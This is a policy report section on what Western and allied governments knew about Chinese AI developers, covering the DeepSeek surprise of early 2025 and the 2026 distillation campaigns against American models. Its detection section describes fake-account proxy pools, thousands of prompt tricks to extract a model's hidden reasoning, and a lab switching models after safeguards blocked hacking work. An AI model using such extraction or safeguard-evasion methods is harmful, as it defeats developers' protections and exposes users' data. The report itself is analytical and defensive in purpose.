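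The official's main evidence was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related bodies. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the count is right, a mention may only mean that a military buyer wanted software built on DeepSeek's freely available weights. The official may have had better evidence that was too secret to release, but an allied government reading the article could not tell whether that was so.

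Congress has published more detail than the agencies. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) made four main findings about the company, which vary a lot in strength:

- DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated as a Chinese military company. Outsiders can check part of this by watching where the app sends its traffic.
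- DeepSeek's model censors its answers in line with Chinese law. Anyone can test this by asking it questions.
- DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation. Only the American developers hold the records needed to check.
- DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. Outsiders have never settled this question.

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Nvidia said it followed American export rules "to the letter".

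The committee's finding on distillation also shows how one piece of evidence can look like several. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had influenced the committee's report. A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted the finding in testimony to the same committee and said that independent reporting supported it. An allied analyst could find the accusation in OpenAI's statements, the report and the testimony, but all three may come from one original source.

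### What allied agencies have published

The best-known public warnings from allied agencies are about data security.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data, including typing patterns that could identify a user. It also found that the app gave different answers when asked in Korean and in Chinese where kimchi came from. In July 2025 the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, warned about weak protection of users' data and about the Chinese state's legal power over the company, and the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration. The Czech warning did not cover open models that an organisation runs locally without connecting to DeepSeek's servers. This exemption makes sense if the worry is data going to China, but a locally run model can be just as good at hacking.

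Taiwan's National Security Bureau came closer to assessing capability. In November 2025 it reported on five Chinese AI apps, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi. Most of its checks concerned data collection and political bias, but it also found that the apps could write attack scripts and code to exploit software flaws. It did not measure how well they did this compared with American models.

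Canadian and British agencies have written about capability in more general terms. In March 2025 Canada's cyber centre examined how China and other states could use AI to interfere in elections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed in May 2025 how AI would change cyber attacks up to 2027. Neither document ranks Chinese developers or estimates what their next models will do. In Britain, UK AISI does that work, and it publishes test results rather than intelligence. All these governments may well have classified assessments that answer these questions better.

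### How much does Washington share?

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership, which grew out of a 1946 agreement on intercepted communications. Other allies usually get less. American officials can mark a report so that no foreign government may see it, and a country that receives a report normally needs American permission to pass it on. The governments don't publish how much of the intelligence they share concerns Chinese AI developers.

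Some American approaches to other governments have become public. In spring 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American models with foreign counterparts. TechRadar reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A diplomat's warning can put the subject on an ally's agenda, but the evidence behind it would be much more useful.

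The most detailed public document is an advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In it, the agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation and call for information-sharing with "allied nations", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The NSA lists only the three American agencies as publishers, though allied agencies often sign such documents. A dozen other countries, including Britain, Japan and Czechia, joined an American advisory on Chinese state hackers in August 2025. Perhaps Washington didn't ask its allies to sign this one, or perhaps they did not want to take sides in what is partly a commercial dispute.

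American analysts also have trouble getting information from American companies. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, says they must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting people in industry, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. These rules help keep spy agencies from gathering information on Americans, but an analyst who wants to ask an engineer in San Francisco about a Chinese training method may have to wait for permission. Companies can still volunteer information, and the September advisory suggests that they do. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each firm targeted. The agencies would have found that list hard to compile without the companies' records.

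### How an AI company spots distillation

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese developers can get round this through proxy services, which resell access using large pools of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

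A single account in such a pool may look harmless because it might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many honest users do. Investigators become suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. They also look for accounts that share payment methods or send requests with coordinated timing.

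Many of these prompts are designed to extract the model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. A rival can train its own model on the answers alone, but training on the reasoning also teaches that model how to reach them. Anthropic therefore hides or summarises much of this text. One Chinese lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

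The company then has to work out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic compares internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and asks other companies whether they have seen the same users. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, it compared the timing of the requests with the developer's public product plans.

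These methods don't catch everything. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said American companies' efforts against misuse had "mixed success", partly because stricter checks make the products harder for honest customers to use. A developer can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude without ever contacting Anthropic. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, did this.

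### The disclosures of 2026

In a February memo to the House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of reaching its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. According to Tech Digest, OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect the models' outputs for distillation. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that in the same month Google disclosed a campaign of about 100,000 queries.

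Anthropic has published the most numbers. On 23 February it reported over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026).

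Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
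| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't give a fair ranking. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* says the figures do not show how common distillation is across China's AI sector.

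The June Alibaba count of 28.8 million exchanges comes to 640,000 a day. Even if all of those fell within the later count's May-to-July period, at least 122 million would remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or nearly 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace around the time of the letter, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. If it had missed traffic, other early counts may also be far too low.

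### What the traffic revealed about the developers

For a government, the most valuable part of the September report is probably what Anthropic learned about the labs' own work. Chinese engineers used Claude for more than copying its answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to help build internal infrastructure and study model designs, and that Zhipu used it to grade its models' outputs and filter training data. Governments might never learn this from the companies' technical reports.

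The records could also have given early warning of a dangerous model. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into hacking puzzles. They first tried to get solutions from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because its safeguards kept interfering. They then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Testers later found GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than earlier open models. A cyber agency that had heard about the puzzles in July could have started preparing before the release. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but it does not say in its report whether any government heard about this campaign in time.

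In another example, Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The targets of such a campaign show which skills a developer wants to add next, but not whether it will succeed.

Anthropic says that some of the traffic came from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. The two companies secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who Anthropic judged was probably linked to the Chinese military. The user thought Moonshot's Kimi was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. This is rare public evidence of how people connected to the Chinese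 state use commercial AI, but it doesn't show that Moonshot knowingly worked for the military. Chinese agencies will probably now be more careful about which services they use.

The forwarding also means that an institute sending test questions to a Chinese developer's service can't be certain that the Chinese model answers them. There is no public evidence that this distorted the British-American test of K3, but the risk is another reason to test the downloaded weights instead. The more immediate problem for European users is privacy. Xiaomi sent conversations to Claude that contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of users, many of them from routing services popular in Europe and the United States. European privacy regulators therefore have their own reason to ask Anthropic and Xiaomi for details.

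### How the accused and governments responded

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper covered the June letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind American companies. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

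After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry promised to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Developers often use a large model to train a smaller one of their own. But the ministry's point doesn't address the specific charges of fake accounts, stolen payment cards and forwarded customer data. Fortune (2026) describes the argument as a dispute over what counts as theft and what is normal industry practice. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors and artists who accuse them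 of training on copyrighted work without permission.

The U.S. government has warned and threatened more than it has acted. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made the accusation in an April 2026 memo. Uren doubted that the American plan would frighten Chinese labs. According to Lawfare, the administration was preparing in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not follow through. DW reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and President Trump threatened to block Chinese models, which Beijing called "technological bullying". The September advisory mostly recommends that American developers improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected distillers, and share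 information with one another.

The advisory goes further than the companies on the Chinese government's role. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the government was probably aware of the campaigns. According to CyberScoop, they believed it had tacitly encouraged the campaigns rather than directed them. The companies' server logs are unlikely to show what officials in Beijing knew, so this judgement may rest on secret intelligence, but the press accounts of the advisory give no evidence for it.

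### How far can allies trust the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI know more than any outsider about who uses their models, and they gain if governments restrict their Chinese competitors. Anthropic openly campaigns for chip export controls. In its June letter, it asked for penalties on Chinese labs and reminded the senators that Alibaba's shares trade in New York.

The companies' claims about traffic volume are the most believable. They can count requests, and Anthropic admitted embarrassing facts, such as receiving 151 million exchanges that it attributes to a company it claims to exclude. Its claims about who sent the requests are a little weaker, because proxy networks serve several customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could have attributed some of the traffic to the wrong lab. It says it has high confidence in its attributions,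 but it hasn't published the records that would let others check them.

It is much harder to establish how much the Chinese models gained from this. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason, so 23 million exchanges would be more than enough for useful training. But the 23 million include customers' requests, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how many exchanges went into a finished model or how much worse it would have been without them. Anthropic says distillation produced large gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but those experiments don't show how much of Kimi's or Qwen's performance came from distillation.

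Release dates help check these distillation claims. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and the September advisory links Fable 5 to K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but they can't explain the months of work before that. Anthropic's own September account of Moonshot mentions mainly Opus models. CyberScoop's summary of the advisory lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and a later model. Grok 4 came out six months after R1, so it could have helped only with the later model.

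Anthropic's argument about export controls needs the most caution. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so the progress does not prove that chip controls have failed. This is reasonable if distillation helped as much as Anthropic believes. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because the American company's chips produce the answers and the Chinese lab needs its own only to train on them. If that training takes much less computing power than developing the same skills independently, distillation makes chip controls less effective. A Dutch or Japanese official could accept all of Anthropic's traffic figures and still disagree with its conclusion about chips.

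The companies may also learn less in the future. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese labs stop distilling its models or switch to buying transcripts, Anthropic and the governments it informs will know less about what those labs are working on.

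## Why did DeepSeek's releases surprise governments in early 2025?

DeepSeek had been publishing papers and models for more than a year before its R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. Specialists knew the company well, but senior officials in Washington and allied capitals seem to have known little about it. Most likely, the specialists' knowledge didn't spread far within governments, partly because many people there believed American chip controls had left China well behind. The intelligence record is still classified and could contradict this account.

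### What was public before the shock

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, is buying thousands of Nvidia chips |
| 2023 | Liang founds DeepSeek, and Chinese media profile it |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek releases Coder V2, a programming model |
| July 2024 | Liang explains his strategy in a long Chinese interview |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model |
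| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of R1 online |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, with its weights and technical report |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia loses $589 billion in market value |

The Cipher Brief points out that the 2023 profiles described DeepSeek's new 1,950-square-metre office and its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). A reader could have concluded from them that DeepSeek was more than a hedge fund's side project.

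Western readers had warnings too. DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before January 2025, according to an opinion article in Institutional Investor. The article also quotes a Bloomberg columnist who reported most of the January story about seven months early. She wrote in mid-2024 that Coder V2 had impressed programmers around the world, and that its developers claimed to have beaten competitors at a fraction of the cost of American tools, despite Washington's chip restrictions.

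DeepSeek's Chinese rivals had to respond even sooner. According to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, V2 was so cheap to use that it set off a price war with ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The November preview was the clearest warning. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model ten weeks earlier. DeepSeek reported that its preview matched OpenAI's model on hard mathematics tests, and anyone could try it on the company's website. DeepSeek had not yet published the weights or the method, so observers still had reason for doubt.

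By the end of December 2024, DeepSeek had published its V3 report, which included the cost figure that later alarmed investors. Nvidia's shares fell 32 days after the report came out. Even R1 took nearly a week to become big news in the West, according to *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025).

### Who was surprised in the United States?

The Cipher Brief reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed" surprise, but it names none of them. Named officials were less direct in public. On 27 January, President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, inferred surprise from the administration's reaction, not from an admission.

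The next day Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, claimed the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed the model, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the chip controls in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), but did not say whether DeepSeek had surprised him.

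The Washington Times (2025) reports that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior American officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials and whose team held these conversations, said the jarring part, for the company and the government, was that a Chinese laboratory had caught up before any other American one.

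At least some officials had an accurate estimate of how soon a rival would catch up. But OpenAI had not expected the rival to be Chinese, so it probably did not tell them to watch AI companies in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

University researchers were much less surprised. In *China's AI Breakthrough* (Economy, 2025), a podcast from Stanford's Hoover Institution, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that none of the Stanford AI faculty she met a couple of weeks after the shock found DeepSeek surprising, because they had been following it for a couple of years. Zegart said it had surprised investors and the CIA, but gave no source for the claim about the CIA. The host, Elizabeth Economy, described a meeting in California where DeepSeek had surprised the China experts but not the people from AI companies.

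Economy's account is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's. Engineers at American companies may have followed DeepSeek closely while their executives and government-relations staff paid more attention to American competitors.

### What happened at the Pentagon

According to the original Bloomberg story, which appears in The Star as *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code in autumn 2024. Employees connected to the chatbot for at least two days in January 2025, before the Pentagon began blocking the website. The Cipher Brief differs from this account. It mentions reports that Pentagon employees used the chatbot in autumn 2024, and takes this as a sign that some national security staff knew what it could do.

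According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the security teams did not worry about the autumn downloads because they had not realised the code was connected to China. If that is right, the US military had DeepSeek's software on its own computers months before the shock, but this warned nobody in authority about Chinese AI. The people who downloaded it presumably found it useful and had no reason to write a report about it.

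### What did allied governments say?

Public statements suggest that British ministers were catching up. In late January the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, praised the Chinese developers but added that "we haven't had time to fully understand it", according to *DeepSeek* by Walters, Maitlis and Goodall. V3's weights had by then been public for about a month. Either the British safety institute had not studied the model, or its findings had not reached Kyle, or he preferred not to discuss them.

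On 14 February, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle cited DeepSeek as proof of how sudden and unpredictable innovation could be. He also announced that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Britain would share the results with allies but not publish them. The instruction suggests that the institute had not already made Chinese models a priority.

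Parliament learned very little about DeepSeek from the government's answers. Asked about DeepSeek's military uses and links to the Communist Party, a Foreign Office minister called using the model "a personal choice" in a written answer on 10 February (Chapman 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Another member asked what assessment the government had made of the risk to national security. The reply on 26 February said that the institute tests advanced AI from anywhere, but gave no assessment (Vallance 2025, *National Security*).

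Other British statements concerned personal data. The AI minister, Feryal Clark, advised people to find out how DeepSeek would use their data, and officials privately asked businesses to be careful about what they shared with Chinese apps, according to Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won't Ban It Yet* (2025).

French officials were more enthusiastic. The prime minister's foreword to the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) compares DeepSeek to a Chinese meteorite that suddenly appeared in the sky. DeepSeek's releases were partly good news for France because it was about to host the Paris AI summit and wanted to show that Europe could still compete. The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap* (2025) reports that one of the summit's organisers said some players wanted people to believe the race was over, and that the news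 from China showed otherwise.

The European Commission took questions on DeepSeek on 28 January. Its recording, *Midday press briefing from 28/01/2025* (2025), lasts three minutes.

DeepSeek complicated the Japanese government's draft energy plan, which was published in late December, just as V3 came out. The draft projected that electricity generation would rise by 10 to 20% by 2040, partly because of AI. After the shock, the industry ministry said it was hard to predict how one technology such as DeepSeek would affect electricity demand, according to Reuters' *Difficult yet to predict DeepSeek's potential impact on power demand* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning* reports that Japan's digital minister, Masaaki Taira, advised officials to avoid DeepSeek until the government had settled concerns about data protection.

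*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted the app for similar reasons.

None of these statements shows whether an allied government had examined V2, V3 or the R1 preview before 20 January, and none contains an official estimate of how good the models were. Ministers who spoke of a sudden arrival may have been describing public attention rather than what they themselves knew.

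### What did each source hold before 20 January?

| Source | What it held | Who had it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct channels | US-China talks in Geneva; some EU and French diplomacy | The governments involved | No published account mentions DeepSeek |
| Papers and filings | Designs of V2 and V3; V3's chip-hours and cost | Anyone | R1's method; no company accounts |
| Model testing | Weights of V2 and V3; the R1 preview online | Anyone | No government institute appears to have published a test |
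| US assessments | Nothing public on DeepSeek | Unknown | CAISI's first evaluation came in September 2025 |
| Chips and data centres | Purchases of A100s and H800s | Nvidia; in part, specialist analysts | The total number of chips |
| Intelligence | Unknown | US agencies, perhaps some allies | Still classified |
| American companies | OpenAI's estimate of its own lead | OpenAI and some US officials | OpenAI did not expect a Chinese lab to catch up first |

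DeepSeek's papers were the best source, because they listed the company's staff as well as technical details. After the releases, Zegart had a research assistant use AI search tools to look up the 223 people named on five of the papers. The assistant found detailed records for 201. More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never trained outside China, which contradicted the common belief that China's best AI researchers train in America. An intelligence agency could have done much of this work before January, since most of the company's papers were already public.

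Testing was the biggest missed opportunity. Governments had 25 days between the release of V3's weights and that of R1. UK AISI and CAISI later needed only a week to publish a first assessment of Kimi K3. Ministers would have learned from a similar test of V3 over the new year that a Chinese company they had barely heard of was giving away a model close to the best American ones. That test could not have measured R1's reasoning, but testers could have tried the preview on DeepSeek's website.

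American export records would probably have been of limited help. Goodrich explains that DeepSeek had over 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls of October 2022, and could legally buy the A800 and H800 for another year. Those sales didn't require a licence, so the Commerce Department would have had no licence applications naming DeepSeek, though Nvidia's sales records would have shown more.

It is unclear whether American companies had noticed DeepSeek using their models. CSIS's *DeepSeek* recounts that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation soon after the release. If an American company had that evidence in 2024 and showed it to a government, that government would have known that DeepSeek was working on something ambitious. No public account shows that anyone passed on such a warning.

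### Did governments fail to collect the information?

This explanation fails for everything DeepSeek published. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, told Congress that the research was public and the company's reliance on American chips was known, "and yet its impact caught Washington off guard" (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025).

A lack of intelligence could still explain the surprise at R1 itself. Between November and January, only DeepSeek's staff knew how good the finished model would be and when they would release it. An agency with a source inside the company might have learned this, but The Cipher Brief argues that American agencies still gave most of their resources to traditional threats.

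The same article suggests that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese subsidies. Hangzhou offered AI developers vouchers for computing power worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year, so its startups deserved attention. The V2 price war would have been a better clue, because an analyst in 2024 relying on a local voucher scheme would still have had to pick DeepSeek out of China's many technology companies.

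### Did they misread it?

The Pentagon's security teams had DeepSeek's code but apparently didn't recognize where it came from. This failure to identify a product doesn't show that any analyst had studied the models and underestimated them.

Officials may also have misread OpenAI's estimate. Goodrich says Americans thought they had a two-year lead over China. If officials believed that when they heard OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competition, they would naturally have thought of Google or Anthropic, because both numbers could be true if the competition was American. The R1 preview should have raised doubts, since it appeared only about three months after the briefings, if Mulligan's dates are right.

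Most of the evidence suggests that few officials read DeepSeek's papers, which is one argument against the idea that many officials misread them.

### Did the knowledge fail to reach decision-makers?

This explanation has the most direct support. The commentator Brian Chau writes in *How DC Missed DeepSeek* (From the New World) that he never heard anyone in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024. He estimates that common knowledge among researchers and companies takes about two years to reach the capital. This is one person's experience, and he did not attend classified meetings, but Zegart and Economy also saw that technical people were well informed while policy people were taken by surprise.

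Fist blames a shortage of technical staff. Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own description of its models because the government had no independent analysis. The people who build the best models are often in their twenties and work almost entirely outside government, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. Age is a crude measure of expertise, but the shortage is real, and governments need people who can read a dense engineering report, see why it matters and explain it to a minister.

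The presidential transition made this harder. DeepSeek released V3 the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. The officials OpenAI had briefed in the summer were leaving or had left, and many of their successors had not started. A memo about V3 in late December would have had only a few weeks to reach anyone who could act on it.

The British government had been in office since July 2024, so the change of US president cannot explain its surprise. Britain had what Kyle called the largest government team in the world for understanding AI capabilities and risks. If that team knew about DeepSeek, the information either did not reach Kyle or did not seem urgent enough for him to mention.

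### Did export controls make officials complacent?

Sullivan has said the theory behind the controls was that a large lead in computing power would help the United States sustain and extend its lead in AI. Many people outside government drew a stronger conclusion. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes a "conventional wisdom" that the United States had a decisive advantage in the best language models, partly because its companies could afford so much computing power. EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, found that the controls had led many to doubt that China could develop a frontier model at all.

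The controls could not have justified that much confidence by January 2025, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. Someone who understood this delay could have supported the controls and still expected a strong Chinese model in 2024.

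Some of the people closest to the policy say they did understand it. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Schneider in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the best defence of a lead in computing power is that it "buys us time". But Buchanan was speaking in late 2025, and people tend to remember their earlier views as more cautious than they were. Better evidence comes from 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence its top recommendation, as The Washington Times reports. The commission's members evidently did not think the American lead was safe.

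So officials probably held a range of views, and no public document shows anyone dismissing a specific warning about DeepSeek because of the chip controls. The belief in a wide lead over China more likely did harm among the analysts below them. An analyst who thinks China is two years behind has little reason to test a preview on a Chinese website, or to interrupt a busy superior with the result. Complacency and poor communication would therefore have reinforced each other, and together they fit the timeline better than the other two explanations.

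Allied governments that relied on Washington to tell them about important Chinese models would have heard nothing about DeepSeek if Washington had not noticed it. They could have downloaded V3 themselves, but they would have needed a reason to look at it.

### How people misread the $5.6 million

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covered only the cost of renting chips for V3's final training run, but within a month people were citing it without most of its context.

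Some journalists attached V3's training cost to the wrong model. Meyer wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million and released it in December, but both the cost and the date belonged to V3. He did mention that the figure excluded earlier research. Walters and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had cost $4.8 million to build, and compared this with the billions that OpenAI and other American companies had spent. Their figure may have been in pounds but mislabeled as dollars, since $6 million was worth about £4.8 million at the time.

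Comparing the rental cost of one training run with billions in spending did more harm than the errors of detail. Those billions paid for data centres, staff, failed experiments and the chips used to serve customers. Mok calls the comparison unfair and notes that 10,000 A100 chips alone would cost close to $80 million. Goodrich cites outside estimates of about $100 million for DeepSeek, including engineering and other accumulated costs. Unnamed experts quoted by Mok say the earlier stages possibly cost more than $1 billion, but they do not show how they reached that figure.

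A fairer comparison is between individual training runs. Fist estimates that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. That is impressive, but someone who compared $5.6 million with $5.6 billion would have thought DeepSeek was a thousand times more efficient.

The misreading reached President Trump, who welcomed the news because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less". A policymaker who believed this could have concluded that chip controls were pointless, or that the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which Trump had announced the week before, was a waste of money. The V3 report doesn't support either conclusion.

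### Was there any real surprise?

Some experts think DeepSeek's progress was roughly what an informed observer should have expected, and that it was investors and the press who were shocked. Fist estimated that DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the best American ones. In 2026, CAISI used a different method and found the same lag for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so V3 and R1 do not look like they suddenly closed the gap.

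Training also gets cheaper every year as developers find better methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was about where this trend would put it. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Over eight months that gives:

4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5

By this estimate, a model that matched an American one from eight months earlier should have cost about 2.5 times less. Amodei also considered V3 weaker than the best American models and allowed another factor of two for that, for a total factor of five. The same reasoning gives a factor of eight over a full year. Fist's factor of ten is therefore between slightly better and four times better than the trend, depending on how good one thinks V3 was and which American model one compares it with.

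Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. DeepSeek's engineers did find new ways to save computing power. In Froman (2025), *DeepSeek*, Sebastian Elbaum of the Council on Foreign Relations highlights their detailed programming of the chips to get around limits on data transfer. But the trend in efficiency is made up of improvements like this one, and even a fourfold advantage is far smaller than the thousandfold one some people imagined.

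Investors panicked for their own reasons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they suddenly doubted the security of the big American technology companies and Nvidia's prospects as the world's supplier of chips, among other things. These doubts were about profits, and a company's shares can collapse even if its technology is still ahead. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day. Goodrich thinks the market panic was "mostly a misunderstanding".

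Pajot (2025), writing for the French think tank Ifri, compares the episode with the alarm in 2023, when Huawei launched a phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese chip. In this view, Washington regularly singles out a rival to spur its own technology industry. That would give American politicians a motive to sound more alarmed than they were.

This evidence is persuasive about the technology but doesn't show that governments expected DeepSeek's progress. Progress can follow a trend and still surprise people who haven't been watching it. Fist himself believes both that DeepSeek was eight months behind and that it caught Washington off guard. Thierer (2025), a technology policy specialist, tells members of Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony* that he is "as stunned as all of you" by how fast China has caught up. Kyle's admission that his government had not had time to understand DeepSeek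 is hard to explain as a reaction to share prices. Informed observers had little reason to be surprised in January 2025, but few of them seem to have been advising ministers.

### What the classified record could settle

American agencies may have written about DeepSeek in 2024. The public evidence would look much the same if they had, because officials normally cannot reveal a secret assessment to show that they weren't surprised. Officials also had political reasons for what they said publicly. Leavitt could blame Biden, and describing DeepSeek as a shock helped those who wanted more money for AI or tighter chip controls.

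Three facts would settle most of the argument: whether any assessment written before 20 January 2025 named DeepSeek as a company close to the frontier, who received it, and whether it said chip shortages would hold the company back. If there was no such assessment, the agencies either failed to collect the information or did not see its importance. If an analyst wrote one but it did not reach senior officials, poor communication was to blame. If senior officials read it and decided that the controls made it unimportant, complacency would be the better explanation.

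Another question for allies is whether Washington shared any such assessment with them. Britain could answer part of this by checking its own files to see whether its institute had downloaded V3 before Kyle said the government had not had time to understand DeepSeek.

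## Could a Chinese advance surprise governments again?

Governments handled Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 better than they had handled DeepSeek's R1. UK AISI and CAISI published test results for K3 within a week, while the first American evaluation of R1 took more than eight months. But officials apparently got access to K3 only when the public did, and its quality seems to have surprised many people in Washington. A developer that didn't release its best model could surprise governments far more.

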